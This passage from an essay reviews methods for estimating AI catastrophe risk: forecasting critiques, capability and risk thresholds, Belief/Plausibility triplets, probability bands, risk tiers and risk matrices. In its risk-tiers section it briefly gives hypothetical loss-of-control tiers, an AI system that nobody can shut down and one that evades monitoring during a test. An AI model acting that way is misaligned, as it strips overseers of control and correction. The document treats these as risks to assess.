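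Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, so a forecaster whose estimate supports the limit must be able to explain the estimate. Their example is restrictions on openly released AI models, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from those models. They consider three ways to justify an estimate: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and the forecaster's own judgement.

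Induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the early example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they were six. Anyone could check his sums, and car insurers have similar records today. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

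Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has a perfect reference class and that events differ in this only by degree. Molly Hickman's reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), builds on this. Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that nuclear war also has few precedents, and that people still learn something by asking which events would make it more likely. That is a good reason to attempt a forecast, but it doesn't show that the resulting figure is right even to within a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about extinction itself.

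Deduction from a reliable theory can make up for a lack of precedents. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated when AI might match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is far weaker than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

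A risk model like SaferAI's is partly deductive, since the total follows from the steps, but each step still needs its own probability. In cybercrime, some of these probabilities can come from data on past attacks. For extinction, most would be guesses, so the total would also be a guess.

### Judgement and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament that included forecasts of extinction by AI, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the superforecasters, and the written reasons were mostly speculation. A good track record is normally a reason to trust someone who can't fully explain a judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at ordinary questions is little reason to trust a forecast of extinction by AI. Likewise, if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections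 announced that aliens would land within a year, people would have little reason to believe it.

They add that scores can't show who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth, and the other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for there to be a 95% chance of seeing that the first is better.

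This overstates the difficulty. The trillion figure arises because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if the true probabilities were all spread between 0 and 1%. A simpler check needs only 300. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the problem of relevance remains.

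Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on forecasters who wrongly call an event impossible, which could push them towards the top of their range. This last point is weaker than the others. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range but is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

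Hickman's strongest reply is about communication. She imagines two people, one who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. They have found a specific disagreement that events might settle.

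The first person's figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already makes one in 100,000, which is ten times the original total. The example is invented, but nobody could have caught the slip if the person had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely". Numbers let readers check whether forecasts are consistent, though two consistent forecasts can both be far from the truth.

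Her other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was divided on whether Russia would invade. This supports numerical forecasts of wars, which have many precedents, but it doesn't answer an objection about extinction.

### Whether policy can avoid a probability

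Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Hickman asks what range they have in mind. A commenter on their essay asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

SaferAI's argument that companies inevitably estimate risk also applies to governments. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe if one were coming. A government that rejects the rule because the risk is too small has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.1%.

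A government might decline to impose a rule because it doubts that the rule would work, or because it believes it has no right to burden people who reasonably disagree. Its refusal therefore doesn't always reveal how probable it thinks the risk is. But Narayanan and Kapoor both decline to estimate existential risk and write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase it. That is a forecast about something unprecedented, and it needs the same kind of justification as a numerical estimate.

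Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which requires a baseline without the measure. For asteroids, the baseline is what happens if nobody intervenes, but for AI it is unclear because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for frequent harms such as fraud. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites 859,532 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Many losses go unreported, and the paper uses an estimate of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year for the worldwide damage from cybercrime. The share due to AI is even harder to estimate. Even so, there are plenty of past cases, and a forecast of next year's complaints can be checked against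 the actual number. An organisation might reasonably decide that such a forecast isn't worth the money, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that it is impossible.

### Harford on "P(doom)"

The economist Tim Harford is more concerned with what people do with the numbers. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), published in October, criticises the habit of exchanging personal estimates of the "probability of doom". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

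Harford contrasts this with the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. This method fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford sees an advantage in including smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn something about the larger ones. How much they can learn depends on whether the larger disasters would have the same causes.

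He also doubts that an accurate forecast is always useful. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their numbers might have been perfectly right, but they neglected to ask whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, which was the question the company needed to think about.

A register entry reading "customers switch to small computers" would have helped them more than the graph, even without a likelihood. But they could just as easily have left it out of a register. Harford's criticism applies best to a single headline figure with no account of how the disaster would happen. It applies less to SaferAI's method, which starts with scenarios, though SaferAI's analysts can also miss the scenario that matters.

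### Why Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds

Words can also set a limit on what an AI developer may do. For example, a capability threshold might name the ability to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers commonly use such abilities as a proxy for risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, though they think risk thresholds are better in principle.

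They prefer risk thresholds in principle because these limit harm itself. The same capability is more dangerous when more attackers are willing to use it or society is less prepared, and a capability threshold may not reflect this. A company that measures different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can also divide its safety budget consistently between them. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

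Applying a numerical risk limit requires estimating the risk, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about the attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Tests of a model's abilities are imperfect too, but Koessler and colleagues judge their results to be much less uncertain than risk estimates. They also warn that a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and that the uncertainty makes this easy.

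Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, even when a framework uses capability thresholds. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits used in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

Koessler and colleagues propose to solve this by using the number to help set capability thresholds, which then guide release decisions. As in the framework by Campos and colleagues, a company would start from a risk threshold and use a risk model to find which abilities would push the risk above it. Before a release, it would mainly test for those abilities. A company that skips the risk threshold may consider only whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm is, and set its capability threshold too low. Koessler and colleagues want both kinds of threshold to inform decisions without settling them automatically.

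They meant this advice to be temporary and expected risk thresholds to play a larger part as estimates improved. Later work has refined the advice more than it has reversed it. Schuett was also the lead author of *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with various statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but also that reliable ways to estimate risk were lacking (1.23). The average was 0.00 on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The experts answered only a few months after the 2024 paper came out, so the survey can't show whether opinion has changed since.

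At an expert meeting described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought that AI was too new and too general for limits like those in nuclear power and aviation. Others favored numerical limits and replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. Even Jackson and colleagues, who propose Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds, expect capability tests to remain among the most important parts of the process.

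Anterola and colleagues tried to put the 2024 advice into practice. They translated developers' cyber thresholds into expected yearly harm, using a risk model based on SaferAI's method. Many of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and they say the result should help set capability thresholds rather than decide releases. When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure, so they identified what evidence was missing.

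## The case for bands and for measures other than probability

Even when the evidence is too thin for a figure, as Anterola and colleagues found with biological weapons, an adviser can describe how much evidence there is and which way it points, or give a very wide range. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for measuring the evidence. Researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment prefer wide ranges.

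### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die with three visible faces and three hidden ones. One visible face has a star and two are blank. Each hidden face may or may not have a star.

Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one of the die's six faces definitely has a star, so the Belief that a roll will produce a star is 1/6, or about 17%. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two faces definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%. The gap between the two represents ignorance about the other three faces. If someone revealed all six faces, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

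Someone who had to give a probability now might say 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have stars. This assumes that stars are equally common on the hidden faces. If each hidden face were as likely to have a star as not, the probability would be 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. The two answers rest on the same evidence and differ only in what they assume about the hidden faces.

Lohn thinks that the uncertainty about an AI-caused catastrophe comes mostly from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. He accepts that ordinary probability often suits cyberattacks, because they are common enough to produce statistics.

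Lohn writes an assessment as a "confidence triplet" [C, N, I], three numbers that add up to 1. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

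| | Informed expert | Uninformed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The informed expert has all the relevant evidence, most of which points away from catastrophe, while the uninformed expert has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from each wouldn't know that more research might be very useful in the uninformed expert's case and useless in the informed expert's.

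Lohn took the 0.25 from an adversarial collaboration, in which a group worried about AI gave a probability 250 times as high as a sceptical group's. He shows that the two groups could have had the same Belief. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001, and differ only in the evidence against catastrophe and in ignorance. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn acknowledges that their reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ.

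The formula for probability is the weakest part of the proposal. The uninformed expert's 25% depends on the assumption that the unknown 99.6% would divide in the same way as the known 0.4%. Moving 0.001 from N to C would double the probability to 50%. An expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, with a triplet such as [0.25, 0, 0.75], would get 100%. The triplets are more useful for separating what experts know from what they don't than for producing a probability.

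### Combining experts' triplets

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. An analyst has to find out what the other 85% and 80% mean. If they mean ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. If they mean confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable can also multiply the first two numbers in each triplet by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance, which turns [0.15, 0.85, 0] into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

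The next step is to multiply the experts' numbers. With [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's number for catastrophe by the other's number for no catastrophe. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides what is left by its total, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. When one expert is partly ignorant, both rules use the other expert's view for that part.

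Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and disagree about what the articles show, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. For two equally weighted experts, the analyst multiplies the matching numbers, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
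|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty, from experts who are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

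The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a combined Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking the experts what the remainder means, but they must still choose a method for combining the answers. For AI catastrophes, logarithmic pooling seems the most natural choice, because the experts have mostly read the same research.

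Dempster's rule can also produce strange results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a hacker caused a data leak, another is 99% sure that a careless employee did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a software fault. Dempster's rule assigns 100% to the software fault, because it is the only cause that neither investigator has ruled out. Yager's rule would assign 99.99% to ignorance, which is much closer to how a manager would feel after hearing them both.

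### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, so they don't need past frequencies to state one. The Cosmos Institute explains that this approach requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. Someone who knows little about an event can therefore still give a probability for it.

Bayesians can also show how ignorant they are with a distribution, which spreads their confidence over several possible probabilities. If each hidden face of Lohn's die is as likely to have a star as not, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. This distribution runs from the Belief to the Plausibility and has a mean of 5/12. Two experts who both say "25%" might have very different distributions. One might be 95% sure that the right figure is between 22% and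 28%, and the other that it is between 1% and 71%.

Lohn replies that distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that analysts can rarely justify. He has a point, since the weights on the die come from an assumption about the hidden faces, not from evidence. But anyone who has to act must make some assumption about what they don't know, and using the triplet only postpones it.

### From Belief and Plausibility to a decision

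*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of the mathematics, describes rules that extend expected value. A cautious rule assumes the worst outcome wherever there is ignorance, and an optimistic rule assumes the best. *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) gives the formulas for both and for a compromise that Philippe Smets proposed in 1990, which divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes.

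Suppose a government could spend $300 million to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss without the measure would be:

| Rule | Formula | Informed expert | Uninformed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (C + I) × $1 billion | $250 million | $997 million |
| Equal division | (C + I/2) × $1 billion | $250 million | $499 million |
| Optimistic | C × $1 billion | $250 million | $1 million |

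If the government trusts the informed expert, it should keep its money whichever rule it uses. If it trusts the uninformed expert, it should pay under the cautious rule or equal division, but not under the optimistic rule. The triplets affect the decision only after the government has chosen how to treat ignorance, and it cannot settle that choice with evidence about AI.

Each rule has drawbacks. Under the cautious rule, a complete lack of evidence, [0, 0, 1], would justify spending up to $1 billion. The measure might also have unknown dangers, and their Plausibility would be just as high. The result of equal division depends on how people list the outcomes. If the government distinguished a small catastrophe from a large one, two of the three outcomes would be catastrophes, and the uninformed expert's probability of catastrophe would rise from about 50% to 67%. The optimistic rule ignores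 any danger that nobody has yet found evidence for.

Lohn expects that high Plausibility could lead governments to act more aggressively on AI. This calls for care, since a danger can have high Plausibility simply because nobody has investigated it. Such an assessment is also hard to prove wrong. A Belief of 0.001 with a Plausibility of 0.997, for example, is compatible with almost any outcome.

Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and he doesn't claim that his measures are more accurate. He notes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, though people may find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert claims. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. The housing agency could add both answers to its register without learning the mathematics.

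### Order-of-magnitude bands

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by breaking it into steps or component failures and combining their probabilities. Engineers use it for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so they instead break down the path from the model to the harm. They use bands because they think an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be false precision.

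Assessors work through a long list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms would be possible. They consider the harm a system could do by being very good at something dangerous, as well as harm from its mistakes. Wisakanto and colleagues cover many dangers in modest detail because they think a precise analysis of a few might miss the important ones.

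Each scenario then gets a likelihood level and a severity level. Likelihood level 8 covers probabilities from 10% to 100%, level 7 covers 1% to 10%, and so on by factors of ten. Severity runs from level 1 (at least one death or $10 million of damage) to level 6 (at least 500 million deaths). A fixed table converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Here is an invented assessment that uses their scales:

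| Entry | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Within five years, criminals use an AI model to shut down a regional power grid |
| The model can plan such an attack | 50% |
| Criminals use it for one, if it can | 20% |
| The attack causes $10 billion of damage, if they try | 2% |
| Whole scenario | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| Likelihood | Level 6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) |
| Severity | Level 3 (at least $7 billion) |
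| Risk level | 5 |
| Main assumption | Grid operators don't improve their defences; if they do, 2% is too high |

Assessors must record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members make separate estimates and then discuss them, much as SaferAI's experts do. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. This rule guards against complacency but makes the results a poor guide to what the team as a whole expects.

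The band preserves enough information for many decisions. A chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of between $10 million and $100 million. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth buying at $5 million and too expensive at $200 million. At $30 million, the band wouldn't show whether to buy it. The estimate of 1 in 500 gives an expected loss of $20 million, which suggests that the safeguard costs too much, but the estimate may not be reliable enough to support that conclusion.

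Like Queensland's scale, these bands can hide an improvement. If a cheaper safeguard cut the chance of criminal use from 20% to 12%, the expected loss would fall from $20 million to $12 million, but the likelihood rating would stay at level 6. The top band includes both an 11% and a 95% chance of disaster.

Assessors who kept only a band for each step would lose much more. The 50% and 20% both fall in the band from 10% to 100%, and the 2% falls in the band from 1% to 10%. Multiplying the limits of these bands gives a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. That range covers three likelihood levels instead of one, and each further step would make it wider. Assessors can place a long scenario in a single band only if they judge its steps more finely than the bands allow.

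The conversion to risk levels discards further information, as in an ordinary risk matrix. A global catastrophe gets risk level 8 whether its probability is 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 110. If it killed 500 million people, the expected toll would be about 56,000 at the lower probability and 4.5 million at the higher. The summary also reports the highest risk level for each group of scenarios and does not add the scenarios together. If ten independent scenarios each had a 1 in 500 chance, the chance of at least one would be about 2%, which is in the next band up. A separate grid shows how many scenarios fall in each cell, so a careful reader could notice that the risks add up.

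The published scale has a gap. Level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no band. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves cite an aviation standard that requires the chance of catastrophic failure to be below 1 in a billion per flight hour.

An assessor who uses bands still has to place each unprecedented event within a factor of ten, and the two groups' estimates in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 250. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, lists subjective probabilities among the method's weaknesses, along with high cost and the danger that ready-made examples will narrow assessors' thinking. The method also lacks a public test. In 2025 PRA for AI offered the tool as an early-stage spreadsheet and listed a detailed case study among its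 future updates.

### The Oxford convening on risk tiers

An organisation can use different measures for different risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard for risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm, each with safeguards chosen in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured numbers where risk modelling is possible and systematic qualitative modelling where the uncertainty would be unacceptably large.

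Caputo and colleagues' main candidate for numerical risk tiers was cybersecurity. It has an established baseline, organisations already report incidents, and AI will probably cause small harms before large ones because weak systems are easier to attack. Tiers could therefore be defined as an X% chance of Y deaths or dollars of damage. They consider damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on inherently qualitative. They also think the severity of losing control of an AI system is too variable to estimate well at present.

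For such risks, they recommend describing a set of representative scenarios. The complete scenario marks the highest tier, and partial versions mark lower ones. For loss of control, the highest tier might be an AI system that nobody can shut down, and a lower one might be a system that evades monitoring during a test. If this isn't possible, developers should use tiers based on capabilities instead.

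Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer to each boundary, so that a measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. If a tier began at a 1% chance of a given harm and estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, a developer might apply that tier's safeguards from about 0.33%. The buffer would be larger where measurements are worse and in higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. This lets a developer use an uncertain estimate without treating it as exact, although someone still has to estimate the size of the error.

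The compromise is sensible, but it has narrower support than the number of similar proposals suggests. Its authors include Wisakanto, Schuett and several people behind SaferAI's methods, so it is not independent confirmation of their work. It also leaves open the hardest practical question, which is when to use numbers and when to use qualitative tiers. Caputo and colleagues call for criteria for making that choice but don't supply them. Without such criteria, a developer that dislikes what a numerical estimate would show could declare the risk too uncertain to quantify.

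## What is lost when risks are put into words and matrix cells

A developer that describes a risk in words withholds some of what its assessors know, even if it doesn't mean to. Readers lose more when they interpret the words more differently from one another, and when a more precise estimate would have given them more real information.

### Agreeing on a phrase without agreeing on a risk

In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he learned that an official had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely, he asked the colleagues who had approved it what they had meant. Their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites this spread as a warning about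 imprecise language.

Ten years later, President Kennedy misunderstood an estimate in a similar way. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the US military chiefs gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

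Words can also blur the difference between how probable something is and how good the evidence is. "High confidence" is supposed to describe the evidence, so an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but many analysts use it to mean that something is probable. A 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the previous year's election included a guide to 14 probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. It said that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence, and the National Security Agency moderate confidence, that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win. A reader can't tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or about the evidence.

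An organisation can publish a range for each term, as Queensland does with "unlikely" (6–25%) and the UN's climate panel does with "very likely" (at least 90%). The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and put numbers on the terms. The volunteers' numbers were closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended, lower for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the project management blog Eight to Late, cites this research to note that interpretations can vary hugely even when people have guidelines. Printing the range beside the term in each sentence brought readings closer to the panel's meaning. The housing agency would therefore do better to write "unlikely (6–25%)" in every entry than to rely on a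 key at the back of its register.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

A printed range removes most of the ambiguity, but it doesn't show where in the range the assessor's estimate fell. That matters only if people can reliably make such fine distinctions. Many foreign-policy analysts think they can't, and regard a figure like 63% as arbitrary detail added to a gut feeling. Coarse categories could even improve accuracy by stopping overconfident people from giving extreme estimates.

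Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, participants gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The dataset has 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from 1,832 people, each of whom made at least 25 forecasts in a year.

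The researchers rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above about 67% became 83.3%. They tried two categories, which is roughly as much detail as a reader gets from phrases such as "we judge that", and three, to match low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried two sets of seven categories, one with equal widths and one following the US intelligence community's official terms, which cover narrow ranges at the ends of the scale and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely".

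The table gives the average increase in Brier score, where a higher score means lower accuracy:

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
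| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Using only two or three categories discards information, and the best forecasters lose the most. In comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, one of the researchers, Barbara Mellers, complained that coarse scales discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". But most forecasters lose less than 1% of their accuracy with seven well-chosen terms, as the first column of losses shows. That figure assumes that readers take each term to mean exactly the midpoint of its range. Kent's colleagues would not have done so, so the actual loss is larger.

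The percentages for superforecasters are so large because a few questions with Brier scores near zero can dominate an average. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. With three categories, the 2% becomes 16.7% and the score becomes 0.0278, about 70 times as high, although both are good scores. The median losses for superforecasters were much smaller, at 55% with three categories and 142% with two.

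Allowing for both outcomes gives a fairer idea of the damage. If 2% is the right probability, rounding increases the expected Brier score by the square of the distance between 2% and the rounded figure. The expected score rises from 0.0196 to 0.0411 with three categories, but only to 0.0222 with seven equal ones. It hardly rises at all with the official terms, whose lowest category stops at 5%. This is why superforecasters lost 40% with the seven equal categories and 6% with the seven official terms, so the position of the boundaries mattered more than the choice between words and numbers.

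### Very small probabilities

The official terms' good result doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because the Brier score depends on differences in percentage points, while expected loss is proportional to probability. If the right probability is one in 10,000 and a forecaster reports 1%, the expected Brier score rises by only about 0.0001, but the estimate of expected loss is 100 times too large. A category that runs from 0 to 5% would give both probabilities the same label.

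Some forecasters can tell such small probabilities apart better than others. Jeffrey Friedman told the museum that precision was especially valuable for very rare events, and the published results support this for superforecasters. Rounding only the forecasts below about 14% into a single category made superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For the forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3.4% worse but improved the median by 0.5%. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters' lowest estimates therefore contained little extra information, and some were overconfident.

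Friedman and colleagues also asked how many categories each forecaster's estimates could support before further detail stopped making a measurable difference. The average superforecaster's estimates supported about 11. Numeracy, education and thinking style did very little to predict this number once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill. The number was higher for people who had an hour of probability training or worked in teams. It was also higher for people who answered more questions, although this may partly be because a longer record makes small losses of accuracy easier to detect.

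The forecasters in the study were all volunteers, and they were not randomly assigned to use words or numbers. The average forecast was made only 76 days before the question closed, so the results provide little evidence about risks five or ten years away. They do show that numerical detail about world politics is not always arbitrary.

### How a matrix can reverse two risks

A matrix combines two sets of categories, and this creates errors even if the assessors' estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood into bands of 20 percentage points and damage into bands of $20 million, and multiplies the two ranks:

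| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% (rank 2) | $39 million (rank 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | $15.2 million |
| B | 21% (rank 2) | $41 million (rank 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | $8.6 million |

Risk B gets the higher score although A's expected loss is nearly twice as large. This happens because B's extra $2 million of damage puts it in a higher damage band, while the 18-point difference in likelihood leaves both risks in the same likelihood band.

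In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats an example of the same error with a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating because it is more severe, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

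In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox, the critic whom Talbot answers, studied how general these errors are. He measured the size of a risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and started with three modest requirements. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in a risk shouldn't move it straight from green to red. And at the red and green ends of the scale, cells that contain equally large risks should have the same colour as far as possible.

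Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why even these requirements are hard to meet. On a plot of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve, because a more likely risk has to be less severe for the product of the two to stay the same. The boundaries in a matrix are horizontal and vertical, so these curves always cut across cells. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, some points in the green cell would have larger expected losses than some in the red one.

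For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colouring satisfies all the requirements:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

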